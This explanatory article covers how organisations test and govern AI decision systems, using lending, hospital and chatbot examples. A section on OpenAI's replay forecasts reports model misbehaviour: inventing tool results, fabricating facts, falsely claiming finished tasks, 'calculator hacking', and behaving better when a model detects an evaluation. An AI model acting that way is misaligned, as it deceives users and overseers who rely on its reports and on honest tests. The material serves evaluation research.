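# How organisations test AI decision systems and learn to govern them: pilots, shadow deployments, A/B tests, staged rollouts and sandboxes

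## What does a firm need to learn about an AI system before it relies on it?

An AI decision system is software that uses patterns in past data to recommend or make a decision about a case, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient a nurse should see first, or which benefit claim an official should check. Many organisations buy these systems from outside developers, who tested them elsewhere on other people's cases. The buyer then has to find out how well the system works on the buyer's cases, how staff use its advice, and what happens to the people concerned. Tests range from running the model on old files to widening its use step by step. Organisations also adopt governance measures, which are rules, reviews, audits and oversight duties meant to reduce harm from AI decisions, and they need to test whether these measures work.

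A fictional lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Thirty loan officers handle about 333 each and can see an AI recommendation to approve or reject as they decide. They approve 6,000 applications, and 300 of those borrowers (5%) later default. The other 4,000 applicants get no loan, so nobody learns which of them would have repaid (statisticians call this the selective labels problem).

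### Why the developer's score does not carry over

The lender's supplier will probably quote a benchmark score, which is the model's result on a fixed set of test cases with known answers. That score depends on the cases as much as on the model.

The best-known illustration comes from medicine. Epic, the market leader in US electronic health records, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A common measure for such models is the AUROC: the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported roughly 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centres. Researchers at Michigan Medicine then tried the model on their own patients and got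 0.63. Measured from the coin flip, half or more of the advertised advantage had gone, and hundreds of health systems had installed the model before anyone published that result. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, use the same case to argue that a model can look successful simply because its developer evaluated it on a different population from the one it will serve. (Michigan's 0.63 is a local number as well. Another hospital would have to measure its own.)

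A score can also mislead because the developer may have trained the model to predict the wrong thing. Bielick and colleagues give the example of models that treat past health-care use as a measure of how ill someone is. People with poor access to care use less of it, so the models underestimate their need. A lender could have the same problem if the developer counted every late payment as a default. The test format can also make a model look better than it is. In a stress test that Bielick and colleagues describe, leading medical models failed when testers changed the wording slightly, yet still produced correct answers after testers removed critical inputs, probably because the models had learned something about the test itself.

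Test scores also become less reliable over time. One study that Bielick and colleagues cite followed four models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years and found that performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year. Another, a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions, found that acting on a model's predictions made those predictions less valid. If doctors treat the patients a model flags, fewer of those patients deteriorate, and the flags start to look like mistakes.

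And a benchmark usually has no loan officers in it, and no losses.

### Three questions that need separate answers

A firm needs to learn whether the system's recommendations are right, whether people make better decisions when they see those recommendations, and whether outcomes improve as a result. A positive answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a positive answer to the next.

Suppose the lender tests a new version of its model on one month of old files. The new version would have advised rejecting 450 of the 6,000 loans that the officers approved. Of those 450 borrowers, 90 defaulted and 360 repaid. Their default rate was 20%, against 5% overall, so the advice helps to identify risky borrowers, even though it is wrong about four out of five of the people it flags.

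If the officers see the model's flags and follow a third of them, but cannot tell the correct flags from the wrong ones, they turn away 150 people, of whom 30 would have defaulted and 120 would have repaid. Defaults fall from 300 to 270, but the lender gains only if a default costs it more than four times what it earns on a repaid loan. If the officers' own judgement helped them pick out the correct flags, so that 60 of the 150 would have defaulted, the break-even ratio would drop to one and a half. The model is the same in both cases, and its accuracy score does not measure how well officers choose which flags to follow. The lender's profit also leaves out the harm to people it wrongly refuses.

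*Evaluation and Monitoring* sorts its measures along the same lines. Technical measures describe the model. Operational measures describe the workflow, such as how many eligible cases get a recommendation and how often staff override it (decide against it). Outcome measures track whatever the organisation bought the tool to change. The chapter says the most common failure in practice is to monitor only the technical measures, though it gives no figures to support this. It is right that outcome measures are difficult because many other things change at the same time, and the organisation has to work out which changes came from the tool. Operational measures can also be hard to interpret. A high override rate may mean that staff have noticed the model is poor, in which case the model needs fixing, or that the screen presents good advice badly, in which case the screen does.

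### The ladder of tests

The tests that firms now use come mainly from drug development, software and banking. Drug developers test a new compound for safety on a small group of people, then try it on a few hundred patients, then run large trials that usually assign patients at random to the compound or to a placebo or existing treatment. They keep watching for rare side effects after approval. Software companies release a new version to a small share of users first and return to the old one (a "rollback") if errors rise. Banks compare a "challenger" credit model with the "champion" in use, either by scoring the same applicants with both or by using the challenger for a small share of real decisions.

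The table puts the resulting tests in order of how many people they touch.

| Test | What the firm does | Who is exposed | What the firm observes | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Tests the model on a stored set of cases, away from live use | Nobody | How often the model is right on those cases | Whether live cases resemble them; what staff do with the advice |
| Replay | Runs a new model on recorded past cases | Nobody | Where the new model would have departed from past recommendations and decisions | What would have followed from decisions that nobody took, such as loans to rejected applicants |
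| Shadow deployment (in medicine, a silent trial) | Runs the model on live cases and logs the output, on which nobody acts | Nobody, as far as decisions go | Performance on current data, number of alerts, technical faults | How staff would react; any effect on outcomes |
| Pilot | Lets a limited group use the system for real, for a limited time | That group and the people whose cases it handles | Actual use, overrides, complaints, trouble in the workflow | Without a comparison group, whether the system caused the change; whether other teams would behave alike |
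| A/B test | Assigns live cases or people at random to two versions | Everyone in the test | The difference in decisions and, given time, in outcomes | Rare harms; effects that appear after the test ends |
| Staged rollout | Widens use or permissions step by step, with a decision at each step | A growing share of all cases | Failures that are rare or appear only at scale | What would have happened without the system, unless some cases stay outside it |

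The first three tests address only the first question. A month of shadow deployment would give the lender 10,000 new recommendations but no information about its officers, because they never see the recommendations. From the pilot onwards, the firm can learn about decisions and outcomes, but only by exposing real applicants to the system. The order can vary. A pilot can contain an A/B test, and a firm that already uses a system may go back to replay whenever the supplier sends an update.

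Between one test and the next comes a decision to go on or stop. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives a compact definition of such a gate. The firm fixes a set of test cases, some measures (accuracy, say, or the gap between groups) and a threshold for each. A system is acceptable if it meets every threshold. Since the firm sees only a sample, it can be wrong, and the gate is sound at level $\delta$ if

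$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{the system is unacceptable}] \le \delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one in twenty of the systems that ought to fail would get through. Alenezi adds that conventional software's behaviour follows from its code, while an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data and trained model. Conditions can also change after the data are collected. A system that passed in January may therefore no longer meet the same thresholds in June, even if nobody has changed it.

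Thresholds for value are harder to set than thresholds for accuracy. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) ask teams to start by writing down what the system should achieve. The system then moves from proof of concept to minimal product to rollout only when it meets criteria set in advance. They treat those criteria as provisional and give most weight to evidence from late stages and live use. The framework draws on interviews, workshops and surveys with Swedish agencies, companies and research institutes, so it records practitioners' experience but does not show that projects run this way turn out better.

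"Sandbox" has two meanings. A technical sandbox is an isolated environment in which a system can act without reaching real systems or people. For example, the lender might let an AI agent issue payments from a dummy account. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with real customers.

### What an organisation needs in order to learn from the tests

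A test result is of little use to a firm that cannot understand it or act on it. Institutional capacity means the records, skills, routines and authority that let an organisation detect, stop and correct bad AI decisions. An outsider could check whether the lender has this capacity by asking to see four things.

For each application, the logs should record the recommendation, the model version, the data it used, the officer's decision and, later, whether the borrower repaid. Alenezi describes systems that trace any prediction back to the exact code, processing run and data behind it. The lender would have to add the officer's decision to that record.

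The firm also needs someone on staff with the statistical skill to judge whether a test was large enough to support a conclusion. If a reviewer checks 200 recommendations and finds 10 wrong, the error rate in the sample is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. If 5,000 checks give the same 5%, the range narrows to roughly 4.4% to 5.6%. A lender that tolerates an error rate of at most 6% can conclude from the second review, but not from the first, that the system is within its limit.

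The third is authority to stop the system, which requires a named person who can switch the recommendations off today and a way for the officers to carry on without them. *Evaluation and Monitoring* advises setting criteria at deployment for taking a tool offline, before any problem arises. The last is memory of past failures, kept in a form that people consult when the next model arrives, including people who joined after the previous one went wrong.

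Existing maturity scales cover only part of this. Jönsson and colleagues use one from Microsoft that runs from level 0, where staff run scripts by hand and nobody tracks performance, to level 4, where the system retrains itself automatically. A firm could reach level 4 without giving anyone the authority to shut the system down. Jönsson and colleagues seem aware of this gap, since they also insist that roles, incentives and decision authority have to change before AI-supported decisions have any effect.

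### How many organisations test locally

Some of the most detailed figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of US hospitals. In the 2023 data, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A later analysis, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, counts hospitals that checked all or most of their models and shows a clear rise within a year.

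| Local check of all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | no figure | 58.1% |

In 2024, roughly three in ten hospitals with such models could not report a local accuracy check for most of them. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to test locally than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Researchers quoted by Fierce Healthcare suspect that hospitals wrongly assume administrative uses are low-risk. Bielick and colleagues note that well-resourced health systems test more than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. They propose that similar hospitals pool their validation data and that vendors supply ready-made tools for local testing. They also question whether hospitals that cannot safely evaluate an AI system should deploy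 it at all. Ruling that out would be hard on small hospitals, which may have no other early warning of any kind.

These are self-reports, and "evaluated" can mean very little. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* covers a report based on interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations with AI from outside suppliers, 92% said they had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders took validation to mean checking that a workflow ran properly, while others took it to mean tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. Twenty-seven interviews are too few to establish national rates, but they give a reason to read the larger survey's percentages as upper limits on serious testing.

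Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations, against 69% for predictive models. The paper does not cover local testing, but the questionnaire for the survey behind it (AHA, 2025) has a new item on the share of its generative tools that a hospital has evaluated on its own data. The questionnaire also covers who is accountable for evaluating AI models, but not who may switch one off.

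## What can be learned before the system affects anyone?

Replay and shadow deployment both let a firm try a new system on real cases without affecting anyone. How much the firm learns depends on whether someone can judge an output by looking at it. People can often do this with a chatbot's reply, but not with a refused loan.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published a replay large enough to show where the method works and where it fails. It calls the method Deployment Simulation. As OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it, the procedure runs as follows:

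1. From recent conversations with the current model, the team draws user messages at random. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model, which the public cannot use yet, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds any new kind to its list, freezes the instructions that a grading model uses to recognise each kind, and counts. The resulting rates are its forecasts.
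5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full account by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. The team forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models. Eleven categories concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model had not done.

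The simplest thing to know for a release decision is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests this with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, 13 of the harmful-content rates covered by both replay and Challenging Prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the measured failure rate was 0.0% for every model, so the test could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, replay's lead is proportionally much narrower, with 20 of 27 directions right compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

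Forecasts of the rates themselves were less successful. The table shows some good and some poor forecasts for GPT-5.4, next to the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
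| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate of this behaviour tripled from 11, although the forecast of 1.7 implied a fall. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

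A simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as OpenAI's replay. It did slightly better on average under the scoring rule that the team had registered in advance. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and a test found no evidence that it had an overall advantage (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Replay is therefore more useful when behaviour changes a lot, but a firm does not know beforehand which categories will change.

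The dates of the forecasts also matter. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the replay and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors in the comparison figures. Replay estimated the rates better than Challenging Prompts in 7 of 9 categories in the first version (p = 0.13), 8 of 9 in the second (p = 0.006) and 6 of 9 in the corrected one (p = 0.047). So the only forecasts that OpenAI made before release did not beat its usual test by a statistically convincing margin. Williams and colleagues report all this themselves and say that nobody should call the final result confirmatory.

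They also found where the largest errors came from. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own recorded conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with the real ones. Since the model and the users' questions were the same, any difference had to come from the replay itself. These differences explained most of the worst misses. With a perfectly faithful replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Any firm can run this check. The lender, for example, can run its current model on last month's files and see whether it makes the same recommendations. If it does not, someone may have updated the files since, or the replay may feed them in differently from the live system.

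Models rarely recognise replay as a test, unlike hand-written tests. This matters because a model that detects an evaluation may behave better than it would in use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99 to 100% of conventional tests. Replay can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI says the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. However, OpenAI concluded this in hindsight, and only for one fairly common behaviour.

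Rare failures are out of reach. If a failure occurs at rate $p$ and the firm replays $n$ independent cases, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. For that chance to reach 95%, the firm needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

With 100,000 conversations, a team can therefore expect to see only failures that occur about 3 times in 100,000 or more often. The lender's month of 10,000 files gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, so the system could still make about three serious errors a month even if the replay showed none. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages and reserves its adversarial tests for rarer failures.

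How well a replay predicts failures also depends on how closely the recorded cases match future ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, to test whether outsiders could do it without OpenAI's private logs. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. In the six categories closest to agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has few such conversations. A firm buying a model should likewise be wary of a replay the supplier ran on other customers' cases.

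### The applicants with no repayment record

A grader can judge a chatbot's reply by reading it, but cannot tell from a refused loan application whether the applicant would have repaid.

In the earlier example, replay showed that the new version of the lender's model would have refused 450 of the 6,000 approved loans, and the lender could check each of those against the borrower's repayments. Suppose the new version would also have approved 500 of the 4,000 people whom the officers refused. Those approvals may be its most valuable feature or its most dangerous. Replay can identify the 500 people, but the lender can't tell whether they would have repaid, because it never lent to them.

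This selective labels problem arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released them, and because judges choose whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample of the people a model would have to advise on.

Testing a model only on previously approved borrowers can greatly understate how many of the people it approves will default. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured this error. In a simulation, a test on previously accepted applicants predicted that 1.4% of the people the model approved would default. When the same model chose from the full range of applicants, 21% did. The paper also used real loans that a lender called Monedo had approved at random, a kind of data few lenders have.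 There, the test on accepted applicants typically missed the true default rate by 3.6 percentage points, a smaller but still serious error.

The standard statistical correction gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. At Monedo this reduced the error only to 3.2 points, and it made two of the other three performance estimates worse. One reason is that some kinds of applicant had never got a loan, so the data contained nobody like them to give more weight to. The correction also fails if staff refuse people for reasons that are not in the data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data includes all the reasons.

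Kozodoi and colleagues cut the error to 1.3 points by simulating the missing outcomes. They took a rough default probability for each refused applicant (a lender could use the score from its existing model), repeatedly drew random outcomes from those probabilities, and averaged the results. This costs little and affects no applicant, but it depends on the rough probabilities being about right for refused applicants, for whom nobody has ever checked them. Kozodoi and colleagues could show that the method worked only because they had Monedo's random approvals.

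### Buying the missing records

The lender can make random approvals of its own. Each month it picks 2% of the refused applicants by lottery and gives them the loan anyway. That is 80 people. Because each had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, each stands for 50 refused applicants. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If $p_i$ is the chance that applicant $i$ got a loan, and $y_i$ is 1 if they defaulted and 0 if they repaid, the estimated number of defaults if everyone had got a loan is

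$$\hat{D} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{approved}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

The 6,000 ordinary borrowers count once each and contribute 300 defaults. If 20 of the 80 lottery winners default, they contribute 20 × 50 = 1,000, which brings the estimate to 1,300 defaults among 10,000 applicants. On this estimate, about a quarter of the 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted and about 3,000 would have repaid.

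One month of results is too little to rely on. With 20 defaults among 80 loans, the true default rate among refused applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%. After a year of the same results, that range would narrow to about 22% to 28%. The estimate is much less certain for the 500 people whom the new model would approve, because the lottery reaches only about ten of them a month. If one of those ten defaults, the plausible range is 2% to 40%.

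An organisation can let through a random share of the cases its model would block, and vary the odds from case to case. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an older conference talk by Manapat, explains how the payments company Stripe did this with suspected fraud. In his basic example, a model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each stands for 20 payments the model would block, so the model catches about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and got through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Manapat then suggests letting through more payments near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain, and almost none of those with the highest fraud scores. A risk team might allow $10,000 a month for fraud that it lets through on purpose,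 and this approach spends that budget on the payments the team can learn most from.

The lender could give a loan to 10% of the 500 disputed applicants (weight 10) and to 0.5% of the other 3,500 (weight 200). It would make about 68 test loans a month instead of 80, and 50 of them would go to the group it most wants to learn about. The estimate for everyone else would be less reliable, because each default among them would now add 200 to the total.

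If a default costs the lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the 20 defaults in the simple 2% lottery cost as much as the lender earns on 80 good loans. The 60 winners who repay offset 60 of those. The lottery's net cost is therefore what the lender earns on 20 good loans a month, which a firm with 6,000 loans a month can easily afford.

The fairness problem is harder. Two people with identical files get different answers because of a draw. The lender also expects one in four of the people it lends to this way to default, which can leave them with debts and a damaged credit record. Without a lottery, though, if the officers have been wrong about some group for years, nobody in that group can build the repayment record that would prove it, and each new model is trained on the same one-sided data. The case for a lottery seems strongest for applicants near the cut-off and for small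 loans. The lender may reasonably leave out people who plainly could not afford the repayments, but they then have no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence and the lender has to say that its estimate does not cover them. Even a limited lottery would be unacceptable in some fields; a court, for example, could hardly release a random 2% of the defendants it considers dangerous.

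(Strictly speaking, a lottery no longer counts as a test that affects nobody. Eighty people a month receive money that they would not otherwise have had.)

In medicine, an outcome is sometimes missing because nobody ordered the test that would have revealed it. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. The model's developers therefore know whether a patient has the disease only if a doctor was worried enough to order the scan, although the model would be most useful for the other patients.

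Suppose, for example, that the model detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If 20% of the scanned patients have the disease, two thirds of the model's flags are correct. If only 2% of all patients with an electrocardiogram have it, about one flag in seven is correct, even though the model's detection and false-alarm rates are the same. A hospital could find this out by scanning a random sample of patients for whom no scan was ordered, which would cost money but would not require refusing anyone anything.

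### Running the system in shadow

In the lender's shadow deployment, when an officer opens an application, the live system sends the same data to the new model, including blanks and typing errors. Replaying old files can make the model look better than a shadow run would, because those files may contain corrections made weeks later.

Next, the engineers have to block side effects. A lending system may be able to send letters, change a customer's record or order a credit report, and a credit enquiry made during a shadow test could still appear on a real person's credit history. Blocking side effects gets harder as the system does more on its own. If an AI agent emails an applicant for a missing payslip and the engineers block the email, the agent will get no answer, and from then on the test no longer resembles real use.

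Williams and colleagues worked on the same difficulty for replay, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses, then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. At first it chose the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. These are good results, but OpenAI had complete logs and code, which many firms will not have.

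The lender then logs the officer's decision and the model's for every application. The officers must not see the model's output, or their decisions would no longer show what the lender does without the model.

After a month, the lender has 950 disagreements to review. The model would have refused 450 loans that officers approved and approved 500 that they refused. The reviewers should not know which decision was the officer's, because they may favour a colleague or the machine. The lender should also mix in some cases where the officer and model agreed, since both can be wrong. If reviewers find 6 bad decisions in a random sample of 300 from the 9,050 agreements, that suggests about 180 bad decisions a month that a review of disagreements alone would miss.

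The reviewers' verdict is still an opinion based on the applicant's file. Repayment data takes months or years to arrive and never exists for refused applicants, so shadow deployment does not solve the selective labels problem.

A shadow run is also the time to choose the threshold, the score above which the model flags a loan. A lower threshold catches more bad loans but wrongly flags more good ones, and the lender can count both on live data before any officer has to deal with them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list choosing a threshold among the uses of a silent trial, the hospital term for a shadow run, along with testing how a system fits into the workflow and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

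### A silent trial that stopped a faulty model

Doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto see infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Most cases resolve on their own, but some infants have an obstruction and need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model designed to identify these infants from their first ultrasound images. The model did well in the offline test, with an AUROC of 0.90. It detected 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly classified 69% of the others as unobstructed.

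From August to December 2020 the team ran the model silently. Doctors treated patients as usual without seeing its predictions, which a separate research group recorded. On 523 new kidneys the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had chosen beforehand, the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 without an obstruction. If the team had put it straight into the clinic, doctors would have seen a prediction that every child needed surgery.

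The team suspected that the patients had changed. The new infants were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each infant's age and the kidney's side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The team had trained the model on JPEGs, a compressed format, and the new images were PNGs. Once they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the model reached an AUROC of 0.91, detected 97% of the obstructions and cleared 54% of the other kidneys.

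The team learned which difference had broken the model by running it on images in the form in which the clinic stored them. Joshi and colleagues comment that comparing the patient populations beforehand could have saved time. They may be right, but a list of differences would not have shown which one was responsible, and the plausible explanations, age and side, hardly mattered.

Kwong and colleagues also broke the second trial's results down by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. They report that the model detected more than 90% of obstructions in every group and correctly cleared more than 50% of unobstructed kidneys in each. The second claim is slightly wrong, since their table gives 48% for infants with a swollen left kidney. The small size of some groups is a bigger problem. The trial included only six obstructed kidneys from girls, and the model found all six, a result compatible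 with a true detection rate of little more than half. A lender with 10,000 applications a month can collect enough cases more easily, although its smaller groups may also need several months of shadow data.

The team classed a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so the model was predicting what surgeons would decide. If surgeons operate on some children unnecessarily, the model is marked correct for predicting those operations. Blinding at least ensured that the model did not influence the decisions it was measured against.

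### How hospitals run silent trials

Few published silent trials go as far as this one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) searched three databases for trials published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. Nearly all of the 75 reported accuracy figures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs on site against what was actually wrong with the patient, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. The trials also reported relatively little about the people who would use the system or how they would work with it.

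There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that reviewers found some trials relied on measures with no clinical use, while others reported only the bare minimum. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, concludes that this stage of testing is not yet standardised. Published trials may not be typical, because a hospital that drops a model after a silent trial has little reason to write about it.

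Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), an international group that includes several of the reviewers, is now drafting guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. On the review's evidence, the content of the guidance matters more than whether silent trials are mandatory. A hospital could satisfy a rule that merely required a silent trial by reporting only another AUROC, and still not know whether the patients the model flagged were ill.

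### How people react, and what that does to later cases

Neither replay nor shadow deployment can show whether the lender's officers would follow the model's flags blindly (automation bias), ignore them after the first few false alarms, or use them well. The Toronto team got as close as a silent trial allows by timing the software, which took less than a minute to give a prediction, and asking the doctors and families what they thought of it. These checks show whether people could use the tool and would accept it, but not whether it would change any doctor's decisions.

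OpenAI's replay has a similar gap. It regenerates only one reply, because the next message in the log responds to the old model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. This may well hold for misbehaviour that a grader can spot in a single reply, but it is harder to believe for problems such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which develops over many conversations. Emotional dependence was one of their 20 categories, and they forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 32.1.

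People's reactions then change the cases that come next. Manapat describes a company that trains a fraud model, deploys it, and a year later trains a new one in exactly the same way on newer data. The new model is clearly worse. Fraudsters do adapt, but he attributes the decline mainly to the first model, which had blocked most of the fraud and so left few examples in the new data to learn from. At the lender, brokers might work out which answers get an application approved and coach their clients accordingly, producing applications that no file from before the launch can contain.

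Some statistical methods use past data to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. Joshi and colleagues recommend using them before a live trial, but warn that their assumptions may not hold. The methods also require that staff sometimes made the decision the model now recommends, which is the same problem as with the refused applicants. Otherwise, outcomes have to be measured in live use, which is still rare in medicine. HealthDay (2026) reports a study which found that, of the 1,357 AI medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

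## What does a pilot show, and when does it mislead?

A pilot is the first test that shows how people respond to a system's advice. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, ran an unusually careful pilot of an AI tool in early 2025, and researchers then tested the tool there in a randomised trial. The pilot found fewer clinical errors when clinicians used the tool, but the trial did not find a clear benefit for patients.

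### Two studies of one tool

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and who often has no senior doctor to ask. During the visit, the tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up appears for serious problems. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but still makes every decision.

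*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though the figures in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 for diagnosis or treatment counted as an error.

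The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) also assigned the tool to clinicians at random, so all of one clinician's patients were in the same group (a cluster-randomised design). The two studies therefore differ more in what they counted than in how they made the comparison.

| | Pilot | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
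| Clinicians | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
| Encouragement to use it | Coaching, local champions and individual rankings from March | No additional incentives |
| Main outcome | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result (95% confidence interval) | 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3) | Failure in 2.2% of encounters with the tool and 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

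In the trial, treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the events that came up.

The trial's raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool than without it, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Because failures were rare, that ratio means roughly 23% fewer of them. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, which matters because patients were spread unevenly. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without; at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics do worse anyway, the raw rates partly reflect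 differences between clinics. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16. Overall, the adjusted result is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

### Why fewer errors did not clearly help patients

One explanation is that most of the errors made no difference to how patients later felt. The pilot's figures imply that doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after a visit, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. For example, a patient wrongly given an antibiotic for a cold will usually still recover. Patients may even prefer such errors, since those whose medication the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to look for care elsewhere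 (7.9%, against 12.3% of those given only appropriate drugs).

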